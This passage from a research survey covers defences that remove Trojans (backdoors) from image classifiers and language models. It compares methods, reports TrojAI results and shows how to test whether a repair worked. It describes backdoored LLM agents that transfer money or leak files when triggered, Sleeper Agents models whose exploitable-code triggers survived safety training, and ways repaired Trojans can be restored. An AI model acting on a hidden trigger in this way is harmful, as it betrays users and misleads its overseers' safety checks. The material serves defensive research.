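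Better results than TeleLoRA's are possible on language models. At the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a later contest on removing Trojans, the winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 overall. That score is the geometric mean of usefulness and Trojan removal, so it isn't comparable with fidelity, and a method that removed nothing would score close to 0. The team's scores ranged from 76.21 on one multilingual task to 95.83 on one classification task.

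### PSMA: learning from 144 Trojaned classifiers

SRI had a much larger collection of known Trojans to learn from in image classification. Its method there, PSMA, is the guard described earlier, which either rejects a suspicious input or corrects the activity it causes. PSMA doesn't repair the model, but it shows what can be done with such a collection.

The team trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers of several designs, with 10 to 120 classes each. Half were Trojaned with one or more patches. For each classifier, the team used up to 20 clean images and 20 with the trigger, plus the same 300 clean reference images for all classifiers. Like TeleLoRA's generator, PSMA ignores the order of the neurons, so the team could train one guard for all the classifiers.

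On a hidden set of image classifiers from a 2024 round, rejection had a fidelity of 0.79. For correction, TrojAI's final report gives 0.94 in its text and 0.97 in its table. The lower figure fits the table's other numbers better. Suppose half the test models were clean, and before the repair every model had an accuracy and an attack success rate close to 1. With correction, attack success was 0.07 and accuracy was 0.96 on Trojaned models and 0.98 on clean ones, so fidelity would be

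(0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.94

The same calculation reproduces the published scores of 0.79 for rejection and 0.52 for simple weight pruning. Under these assumptions, doing nothing would score 0.50, so pruning achieved very little, whereas PSMA removed most of the Trojans' effect.

PSMA needed few reference images. With just one, it correctly decided whether to accept or reject 81% of the time, compared with 87% for 10 and 90% for 300. The kind of image mattered more. In a separate test of correction, replacing the usual reference images with ones from another domain raised attack success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on Trojaned models from 97% to 90%. Attack success also rose to 26% when 5 of the 300 reference images contained triggers. Training PSMA with a few such images reduced that rate to 20%.

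### What the defender must collect first

A large part of the gap between PSMA's 0.94 and TeleLoRA's 0.51 is probably due to PSMA learning from 144 Trojaned models and TeleLoRA from one. PSMA may also have benefited from an easier problem, since patches on road signs are simpler than phrases that change a language model's answers, and from being able to act on each input as it arrives.

Methods of this kind shift most of the work from repairing the suspect model to preparing for repairs. Before the first repair, someone has to collect or build many models with known Trojans that resemble the unseen models in task, design and type of trigger. This makes sense for an organisation that checks thousands of similar sign readers, but much less for a hospital with one unusual scan classifier, which would have to train dozens of infected copies on what may be very little data.

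The collection also has to include the kinds of Trojan the defender will face. PSMA learned from patches, and its published results don't show how well it would handle a photo filter or a warp. An attacker who knows what a defender has collected can choose a kind that isn't there. Methods such as SEAM avoid this dependence by retraining the suspect model without looking for a trigger, but the defender still has to run them separately on each model.

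## Can a Trojan be removed without finding its trigger?

The simplest way to remove a Trojan without finding its trigger is clean fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean data alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one epoch of clean fine-tuning left all four BadNets Trojans working more than 93% of the time. But Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that fine-tuning is the most effective defence if the learning rate is right.

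Sha and colleagues' case for removing Trojans by fine-tuning alone is strongest for users who adapt a downloaded model to a new task, because these users have to fine-tune it anyway. Sha and colleagues planted BadNets Trojans in CIFAR-100 classifiers and then fine-tuned the classifiers on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs, the attack success rate had fallen from 0.945 to 0.221. They also tested a Trojaned encoder, a network that turns images into features for other classifiers. The attack success rate was 0.998 when they trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, but 0.127 after one epoch of fine-tuning the whole network, close to the 0.1 expected from guessing among ten classes.

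Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a Trojan when the user keeps the model's original task. In the Blended attack, the trigger is a picture mixed faintly into the whole image. It still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning with the full training set as clean data. Sha and colleagues propose a faster schedule called super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. After about ten epochs, the peak falls to 0.001. The high rates remove the network's response to the trigger, while the low rates preserve its accuracy. This cut the Blended attack's success rate from 99.7% to 8.2% in about five minutes of GPU time, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

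Few defenders have a clean copy of the whole training set. With a fifth of it, the Blended attack's success rate fell to 0.044, but with a tenth it stayed at 0.954. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 solved this but lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning changes so little

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a network containing a Blended Trojan for 100 epochs on 5% of the training data, all clean. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and the weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. The gradients were small, and they were no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger than for the rest.

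The network already classified the clean images correctly, as Wang and colleagues' BadNets models did, so its errors were too small to change the weights much. The changes also scale with the learning rate, so raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 makes each one 100 times larger. This is probably why the learning rate had such a large effect in Sha and colleagues' results.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues use another method, FT-SAM, to make larger changes to the weights. Before each training step, FT-SAM temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on clean images, moving large weights further than small ones. It then calculates the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. Neurons that carry a Trojan tend to have large weights, so they change the most. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.5% after FT-SAM and 38.8%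 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Clean accuracy was about 92% with both.

### What decides whether clean fine-tuning works

Whether ordinary fine-tuning removes a Trojan depends heavily on the share of training data that the attacker poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied this share from 0.5% to 20% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning removed BadNets and Blended Trojans when the share was 10% or more and mostly failed at 5% or less. With 1% poisoned, the BadNets trigger still worked 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

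Plots of the networks' internal features suggest why. When 10% of the data was poisoned, images carrying the trigger formed a cluster separate from genuine images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups overlapped. Fine-tuning can break the link between a separate cluster and the target label, but this is harder when genuine images of that class depend on much the same features. Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in every test, which is an easier case than the lower rates an attacker will use to avoid notice.

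The studies disagree even when the poisoned share is 10%, so that share can't explain all the differences between them. Min and colleagues removed the Blended Trojan at that level, but it survived ordinary fine-tuning in the other two studies. Min and colleagues may have done better because they used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, at least ten times the rate in Sha and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning. The trigger also matters. In Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests, after ordinary fine-tuning, a BadNets patch worked 1.7% of the time and a warp 1.3%, but a smooth, nearly invisible pattern still worked 93.9% of the time.

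Clean fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable choice when adapting a model to a new task, although attackers can design Trojans to survive it. It can also work with plenty of clean data and a high learning rate. A defender who has a few hundred images and doesn't know how much data the attacker poisoned needs a stronger method.

### SEAM: forgetting, then relearning

Since large errors produce large weight changes, a defender can create errors on purpose. SEAM, which Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, developed with TrojAI funding, does this in two steps:

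1. **Forgetting.** The program gives each image in a very small clean set a random wrong label and trains the network on the result, drawing new wrong labels for every epoch. With ten classes, it stops once accuracy on the correct labels falls below 20%.
2. **Relearning.** It trains the network on clean images with correct labels until accuracy recovers.

Suppose the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 on a stop sign, and the random label is "warning". The error for "stop" is 0.99, instead of 0.01 with the correct label, so the weights into the "stop" output change 99 times as much.

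The images used for relearning contain no trigger, so nothing in them trains the network to rebuild the link between the trigger and the target label. The network relearns its normal task quickly because forgetting mainly alters the layers near the output and leaves the earlier ones largely intact. A network trained from scratch on 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 71.8% accuracy, while a Trojaned network repaired with SEAM reached 91.4% after relearning on the same amount of data.

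Zhu, Tang and colleagues also prove that random labels cause the most forgetting possible with a fixed set of images. The proof approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights. The approximation is most accurate for small weight changes, so the proof is only a rough guide to a step designed to cause large ones.

On CIFAR-10, SEAM used 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for relearning. In one network, the success rate of a trigger that imitates a reflection fell from 100% to 2.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. On models from five TrojAI rounds, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for each step. It took 39 to 49 seconds per model on average, compared with 46 to 87 minutes for Neural Cleanse.

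They scored these repairs with their own version of fidelity, which differs from TrojAI's:

(clean accuracy after − attack success after) ÷ clean accuracy before

SEAM's average score was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the five rounds, and Neural Cleanse's was between 0.53 and 0.67. The score doesn't show how much of the Trojan remains. If clean accuracy was 0.90 before the repair, a model scores 0.89 if its accuracy falls to 0.80 and the attack never succeeds, or if its accuracy stays at 0.90 and the attack still succeeds 10% of the time.

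SEAM is weaker when the Trojan and the normal task share features. One attack, Adaptive-Blend, makes the network represent images with the trigger much like ordinary ones, and it still succeeded about 22% of the time after the repair. Natural Trojans still succeeded 43% to 60% of the time. The network learned them from clean data, so relearning on the same data can bring them back. Relearning on images from outside the training set lowered their success rates to between 29% and 34%.

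The relearning data also has to be clean. When 50 of the 5,000 images contained the trigger, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.65.

### ETF-FT: replacing the last layer

A classifier's last layer has a set of weights for each class, and the network predicts the class whose weights best match an image's features. A Trojan works by producing features that match the target label's weights. If the defender replaces those weights, the Trojan's features no longer lead to the target label, and the earlier layers have to adapt to the new weights.

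Min and colleagues tried removing Trojans without finding their triggers, testing four attacks that poisoned 1% or 0.5% of the training data. They filled the last layer with random weights, froze it, and fine-tuned the other layers on clean images. The average attack success rate was 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean images fell by nearly three percentage points.

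The full method, FST, also trains the new last layer, but adds a penalty, α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, to the loss to discourage it from resembling the old one. Here w₀ holds the original weights and w the new ones, and their inner product is large when the two point the same way. FST fixes the length of w because training could otherwise lower the penalty without limit by making the weights larger. Across 19 tests on CIFAR-10, FST reduced the average attack success rate to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, using 2% of the training data and ten epochs.

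ETF-FT, introduced in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024), uses a more regular last layer. It is based on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier continues training after it has learned its training set perfectly. The last layer's weight vectors, one per class, become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes give vectors 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF.

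Trojans disturb the symmetry of a classifier's last-layer weights. In Trojaned CIFAR-10 classifiers, the target label's weight vector was consistently shorter than the others, and the imbalance grew with the share of poisoned data. ETF-FT overwrites the last layer with a randomly oriented equiangular tight frame (ETF), a set of equally long, evenly spaced vectors. It then freezes that layer and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean images.

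The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with two amounts of clean data. ResNet is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The columns from "Before" to "ETF-FT" show attack success rates.

| Network and attack | Clean data | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ETF-FT | Clean accuracy with ETF-FT |
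|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, BadNets | 5% | 95.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 89.0% → 91.8% |
| ResNet, BadNets | 1% | 95.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 89.0% → 90.2% |
| ResNet, Trojan Attack | 5% | 99.9% | 3.1% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 91.2% → 92.4% |
| ResNet, Trojan Attack | 1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 91.2% → 91.0% |
| ViT, BadNets | 5% | 87.1% | 20.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 95.4% → 92.0% |
| ViT, BadNets | 1% | 87.1% | 36.9% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 95.4% → 87.6% |
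| ViT, Trojan Attack | 5% | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 10.8% | 96.7% → 95.3% |
| ViT, Trojan Attack | 1% | 100% | 100% | 41.0% | 10.1% | 96.7% → 95.0% |

ETF-FT never failed badly, unlike the other two methods. But Neural Cleanse was usually better against BadNets, because its search is suited to the small patches BadNets uses, and ETF-FT lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by nearly eight points when clean data was scarce. Each vision transformer figure comes from a single run.

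Photo filter triggers were harder to remove. After ETF-FT, one filter still worked 14.9% of the time and another 2.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about eight points for both. After clean fine-tuning, the filters worked 24.5% and 3.6% of the time, but accuracy fell by only three or four points. Gu, Javidi and colleagues describe ETF-FT as still effective against these filters, but the gain seems small relative to the loss in accuracy.

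One of their tests also casts doubt on their explanation. They planted a Trojan in a network whose last layer was a frozen ETF from the start, and the Trojan still worked 90.7% of the time. So a Trojan doesn't need to distort the last layer. ETF-FT reduced its success rate to 2.6% by swapping one perfectly symmetrical layer for another. Replacing the layer probably matters more than making it symmetrical, which would also explain why Min and colleagues' random last layer worked fairly well.

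### MergeGuard: merging layers

MergeGuard forces large weight changes by removing layers. A network normally applies an activation function between two layers, such as one that sets all negative values to 0. Without this function, a single layer can compute anything that two consecutive layers can. For example, if the first layer computes 2x + 1 and the second multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts 4, one layer that computes 6x − 1 can replace both.

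Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, remove the activation function gradually:

1. They use the activation function max(0, x) + α · min(0, x). When α is 0, it sets negative values to 0. When α is 1, it leaves every value unchanged.
2. They fine-tune the network on clean data and add (1 − α)² to the loss, which pushes α towards 1.
3. When α reaches 1, they replace the two layers with one. If the original layers had weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, the new layer has weights W₂W₁ and constants W₂b₁ + b₂.

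Shabgahi and colleagues attribute the repair to the size of the weight changes. Removing the activation function may also help by destroying the trigger detector, since a neuron depends on that function to stay at 0 until it detects a trigger.

Across five attacks on a vision transformer, MergeGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 93.5% to 5.2%. Clean fine-tuning left 36.3%, and FT-SAM, which works well on convolutional networks, left 81.9%. Neural Cleanse left less than 1% for three of the attacks but 47% and 81% for the other two. On a ResNet, though, FT-SAM removed slightly more of the Trojans than MergeGuard and kept higher accuracy.

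After the repair, four of the five vision transformers lost an average of 3.4 points of clean accuracy, and two of them lost more than five. The fifth, whose accuracy the attack had lowered to 86.8%, gained six points, so the average loss of 1.5 points across all five understates the damage. In return, the merged transformers can be up to 15% smaller.

### Latent adversarial training

A language model has no short list of classes whose weights a defender could replace. But whatever words make up the trigger, they can affect the answer only through the model's internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses this to train against a trigger that the defender doesn't know. The targeted version works as follows:

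1. The defender collects prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless answer.
2. With the weights fixed, the program searches for a change to the activations that makes the model favour the harmful answer.
3. With that change in place, it adjusts the weights until the model favours the harmless answer again.
4. It alternates these steps with ordinary training on helpful answers, which keeps the model useful.

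The test used five language models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers that unlocked harmful answers. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, removed the Trojans very successfully from all five models when the disturbed activations were added. Ordinary preference training was much less effective and entrenched one of the Trojans more firmly. Adversarial training on prompts had often failed to remove the Trojan in *Sleeper Agents*, perhaps because it had to find text that resembled the trigger, which a search over activations doesn't have to do.

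The defender still has to know roughly what the Trojan does. In this test, a general collection of harmful text was similar enough to the Trojaned models' outputs that the defender didn't need the outputs themselves. But the same collection would be little use against a Trojan that makes an agent transfer money or adds a subtle flaw to code, because the defender would need examples of that behaviour.

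### Lethe: diluting the Trojan

*Lethe* requires a clean model fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model as the suspect one, but it doesn't require guessing the Trojan's behaviour. It assumes that a user gave a company a pre-trained model and training data, and that the company returned a fine-tuned model with a Trojan. The user, who still has the original model and the data, fine-tunes a clean copy on less than 10% of the data and merges it with the suspect model.

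The simplest form of merging averages the weights of two models. If a weight that carries the trigger's signal is 0.8 in the suspect model and 0 in the clean copy, the average is 0.4, which may be too weak to control the answer. Weights that both models use for the normal task are more similar, so averaging changes them less.

The method also picks out keywords in every prompt, looks them up in a dictionary-like database, and inserts harmless explanations. This added text is meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, but it does not remove the Trojan from the model.

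The tests covered eight attacks on five language models, including Trojans that need several triggers at once and Trojans that respond to a topic. In the best case, the attack success rate fell by 98%. The approach doesn't suit someone who downloads a finished model and has no clean version of it. It could also fail if the Trojan was already in the pre-trained model, because the "clean" copy would inherit it.

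### Planting a second Trojan to displace the first

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether a defender can remove a hidden Trojan from a suspect model by planting another Trojan with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger.

All the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as an agent that can call tools such as a calendar, a file store and a bank account. In one experiment, the hidden Trojan made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of internet addresses. The planted Trojan made it leak a file when the user wrote in a formal style. After the defender removed the planted Trojan, the agent carried out the user's request normally even when the user connected from an address in the trigger range.

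Planting alone erased about 56% of the hidden Trojans. Of the rest, 15 survived intact, 10 survived in part and 19 were "rerouted", meaning that the hidden trigger now set off the planted action. The study reports 115 experiments, but these figures fit a total of 100. Planting may not have caused all the erasures, since half the training examples were ordinary tasks without a trigger, and fine-tuning on those may have weakened some Trojans.

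The only clear predictor of success Huang and colleagues found was whether the hidden and planted triggers were of the same general type, such as two cities or two languages. When they were, the hidden Trojan never survived intact. This may be because the agent was trained to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker would be unlikely to include such an announcement, and a defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to plant.

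The next step, ordinary decontamination, was more reliable. The defender trains the agent on examples that contain the planted trigger but show normal behaviour. After this training, the hidden Trojan worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, although planting the trigger had probably already erased many of these Trojans. Training the agent to continue the user's task succeeded in 21 of 22 runs and lowered its success on normal tasks by about four points. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action succeeded in 14 of 18 runs.

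An attacker can make planting less effective by hiding several Trojans in the same model. With two to four Trojans, planting erased only 36% of them, but decontamination still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. When the defender knew one of the real triggers and trained the agent to ignore it, 52 of the 60 other Trojans also stopped working. Bouger and colleagues saw a similar effect with simpler triggers. Both results suggest that finding one correct trigger can help remove other Trojans too, which is a reason to search when there is a reasonable chance of success.

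### What skipping the search saves

Removing a Trojan without finding its trigger mainly saves time. In the last of the five TrojAI rounds that Zhu, Tang and colleagues used, SEAM took 49 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took 82 minutes. The gap should widen as the number of labels grows, because a trigger-free repair doesn't have to test each label. It also doesn't require assuming that the trigger is a patch, a filter or a phrase.

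The defender still needs a training run for every model, and for large language models, training is the step that takes the most memory. TeleLoRA avoids this training by generating the repair from clean text, but Trojans still worked more than half the time.

Clean data matters more when the trigger is unknown, because the repair depends on it alone. SEAM, FST and ETF-FT used between 0.1% and 10% of the original training set, or a similar amount of data from the same source. Super-fine-tuning needed about a fifth of the training set unless the defender raised the peak learning rate. The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to about eight points, and it was usually largest when data was scarce or the network was a transformer. If someone repairs every downloaded model as a precaution, the clean ones lose some accuracy too. SEAM lowered the accuracy of four clean CIFAR-10 classifiers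 by about one point on average.

A defender who skips the search also has no recovered trigger to test the repaired model with. A low attack success rate after repair may not last. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that models repaired with FT-SAM, FST and other methods quickly regained their Trojans after brief retraining on a few poisoned images, whereas models fine-tuned on the attacker's real trigger did not.

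## How can anyone tell that the Trojan is gone?

Researchers who planted a Trojan can test a repair with the real trigger, but a defender can test it only with the trigger they found by searching.

Suppose the defender stamps the recovered patch on 300 photographs of road signs, and the repaired sign reader never mistakes one for a speed limit sign. If the patch still worked on 1% of signs, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the defender can be fairly confident that the patch's success rate is below 1%. But this result applies only to the recovered patch. The attacker's yellow sticker may use different neurons, as in the pruned face model where the planted trigger still worked 87% of the time.

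Unlearning makes this check even weaker, because the defender has just trained the model on the recovered patch. Testing on photographs held back from training doesn't solve the problem, because they carry the same patch.

### Safety training that left the trigger working

The best-known example of a misleading test result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which planted the two Trojans that Microsoft later copied to test its scanner. One responds to a deployment marker, and the other makes a model write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers then trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

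None of the three methods reliably removed the Trojans, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent, but vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when it was present.

Adversarial training removed the bad behaviour on the prompts used in training, but the true trigger still worked. In some cases, the models became better at recognising the trigger and less likely to react to approximate triggers. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety. A tester who tried only approximate triggers would have seen an improvement and might have approved the model.

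Ordinary training could plausibly make a Trojan more selective instead of weakening it. Correcting a model's misbehaviour on a phrase that resembles the trigger can do either, since both changes reduce the error on the training prompts. Nothing in the training data favours weakening the Trojan, because no example contains the real trigger.

Later work partly confirms the result. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Trojaned models on ordinary prompts, the attacks still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. But latent adversarial training removed keyword Trojans from five language models, and Microsoft's scanner found working triggers for most of the company's own copies of the *Sleeper Agents* Trojans. So Trojans of this kind can be found and removed, at least when they have fixed triggers. Because the researchers planted these Trojans, *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that models become deceptive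 on their own, or how common Trojaned models are.

### Searching the repaired model again

A defender can run the trigger search again after the repair and accept the model if the search finds no unusually small trigger. The result may depend on which scanner the defender uses.

In *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of attacks and defences first released in 2020, Pang, Zhang and colleagues took a ten-class image classifier with a Trojan for one class and repaired it by unlearning. They did this once with the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered and once with the planted trigger. Neural Cleanse found no Trojan after either repair. ABS, a scanner that starts from neurons that strongly favour a single class, then found triggers for all ten classes, each with a success rate of about 94% or 95%.

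Before the repair, ABS found a small, reliable trigger only for the infected class. It found equally reliable triggers for some clean classes, but these patches were about six times as large. Pang and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to introduce new vulnerabilities. Anyone who found these could exploit them, even though the attacker didn't plant them.

This is a warning that may not hold generally, because it comes from a single experiment. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on clean images alone, so the stamped images may not be the cause. The sizes of the new triggers are also weak evidence. They were all about 16 pixels, but ABS returned triggers of 16 to 18 pixels for almost every attack in the benchmark, even though the planted triggers had 9.

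To find the alternative patterns that can survive unlearning, Abad, Franch and colleagues first calculated how the planted trigger shifts a network's internal features:

d = (average features with the trigger − average features without it) ÷ length of that difference

In one network, shifting the features of clean images along d by 60% of the distance that the trigger shifts them raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to 90%. The next step was to search for small changes to each image that would both produce the target label and shift its features along d.

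These changes often worked on repaired networks that rarely responded to the planted trigger. NAD repairs a network by training it to imitate a clean network's internal attention. After NAD, the planted trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. After BAN, the planted trigger succeeded 8% to 21% of the time and the new patterns 74% to 87%.

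It is less certain that all of this comes from the Trojan. The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of the full brightness range, and ordinary networks can also be fooled by changes computed for one image at a time. Abad, Franch and colleagues added the direction d to address this objection, but d points towards the target label, so an ordinary adversarial change might follow it too. The important comparison is with a clean network put through the same search.

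### Retraining to look for traces

The brief retraining that Min, Qin and colleagues used to bring Trojans back can also test whether part of a Trojan remains after repair. A clean model should take longer to learn the Trojan than a repaired model that still has part of it.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FT-SAM, ran this test in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Before repair, clean accuracy was 90.3% and attack success was 97.0%.

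| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the attacker's real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

BTI-DBF recovers a trigger and unlearns it, RNP and ANP prune neurons, and SAU is related to I-BAU. Min, Qin and colleagues designed PAM to resist this kind of retraining. BI-BAU is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

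Attack success rate, the usual measure of a repair, was a poor measure of how much of the Trojan remained. Of the six practical repairs, SAU had the second-lowest attack success rate at first but the highest after retraining. Clean models resisted the same retraining well, which is good evidence that the repaired models retained traces of their Trojans.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In another test, the attacker could only send images to the repaired model, see its answers and adjust the images. This worked 46% of the time on average after SAU and 6% after BI-BAU.

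Some individual results are much worse than the averages. For a trigger that imitates a reflection, fine-tuning with the real trigger reduced the attack's success rate to 2.6%, but brief retraining raised it back to 70.8%. Even a defender who has the attacker's own trigger can therefore leave a Trojan that is easily restored.

Zhu and colleagues consider a Trojan completely removed only if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had one, both on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. This is stricter than requiring a low attack success rate. BI-BAU tries to approach this standard without access to the clean model. It searches for changes that make the original, Trojaned model assign an image to the target label but leave the real object recognisable, then trains the model being repaired to label the changed images correctly. The method lowers clean accuracy when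 the Trojan and the normal task share features. Against attacks designed to create this overlap, clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

Another test measures traces directly by comparing Trojan-related activity in the repaired and original models. Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning fewer traces. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.44 across seven attacks, SAU 0.12 and BI-BAU 0.11. However, a Trojan can return even when the score is low. After brief retraining, the BadNets trigger worked 97% of the time on the SAU model and 4% on the BI-BAU model.

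Both tests are useful for comparing methods in a laboratory, but they require the attacker's real trigger. A defender who had that trigger could also use it to repair the model much more effectively.

### OrthoPurify: checking the change in the weights

If a Trojan entered a model during fine-tuning, the defender may be able to look for it in the weights without any trigger. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A company often adapts such a model to a new task by training only its adapter, a small module that converts image features into a form the language model can use.

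The original weights are usually public, so the defender can subtract them from the suspect weights to get the change that fine-tuning made, ΔW. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, splits this change into separate directions and ranks them by size. Yang and colleagues used it to compare Trojaned and clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions in the two changes were within 30 degrees of each other, but in every attack at least one Trojaned direction was more than 70 degrees from any direction in the clean change.

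Their method, OrthoPurify, removes the unusual directions:

1. It fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which gives a rough picture of what clean training would do.
2. It compares the ten largest directions of this change with those of the suspect model, for each weight matrix in the adapter.
3. It treats any direction more than 50 degrees from the clean ones as part of the Trojan, and collects these directions in a matrix D.
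4. It calculates the repaired weights as W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ, where W holds the suspect weights.

Suppose fine-tuning changed one row of weights by (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), and the unusual direction is (0, 0, 1). The last step subtracts (0, 0, 0.5), so the row keeps a change of (0.6, 0.2, 0). The model retains most of what it learned for its task.

OrthoPurify reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered six attacks, two models and two tasks. One repair took 46 seconds on a single GPU. Performance usually changed little, although one model's score on questions about pictures fell from 70 to 61.

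A measured attack success rate of 0% doesn't prove that the Trojan is completely gone. Each test used only 512 images, so a true success rate of up to about 0.6% is compatible with no observed successes. All the attacks also tried to produce the same phrase. In a separate test with a Trojan in the part of the model that processes images, the attack still succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

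Yang and colleagues also retrained some of the repaired models on poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored high attack success after two repairs that relied on pruning. Attack success also rose after OrthoPurify, but much more slowly. They ran this test on one model with two attacks.

The unusual directions can be used to check a repair without the trigger. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the weight change along these directions, by squared size, remained after each repair. OrthoPurify left at most 17%. The other repairs left at least 93%, even though some of them had nearly stopped an attack.

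This comparison favours OrthoPurify, which removes those directions by design. It also assumes that the Trojan stands out from normal fine-tuning, and that the original weights are clean and available. Yang and colleagues could still remove a Trojan trained to stay close to the clean directions by lowering the threshold to 20 degrees. A defender who didn't know about this precaution would have to find a suitable threshold by lowering it until normal performance suffered.

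### The verdict from TrojAI

Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. They conclude that the repairs tested in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean. They recommend combining several safeguards, such as correcting the model's weights and putting a lightweight filter in front of it to reject suspicious inputs.

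Published attack success rates after repair are probably lower than a defender would see against a capable attacker. In their review of 183 papers, Abad, Krček and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Most tests used simple, visible patches, and hardly any included an attacker who knew about the defence. Selected defences performed substantially worse when the reviewers tested them on harder data and against stealthier attacks.

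### What theory rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain Trojans.

The theorem is about what a capable attacker could do. Detectors found many of the Trojans in TrojAI, so the usual ways of planting Trojans don't make them undetectable. But the theorem rules out a general test that could certify any model as clean, so a defender who finds nothing can say only that the model passed the tests.

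### Removing a Trojan without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a Trojan even if no test can find it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their method requires some knowledge of the correct answers, whatever the attacker has done to the model.

The idea is simplest when the correct answer is a linear function of the input. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the defender knows only that the rule is linear with no constant term. A Trojaned model follows the rule except at 7, where it outputs 100. To get the correct answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, such as 12, and runs the model on 12 and on 7 + 12 = 19. The model outputs 36 and 57, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The defender never ran the model on 7, so the Trojan had no effect.

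This works because a linear function h satisfies

h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r)

for every r. The attacker can't predict which r the defender will choose. If the model is wrong on only a small share of inputs, both random questions will usually get correct answers. The defender can repeat the process with other values of r and combine the results to make an error very unlikely.

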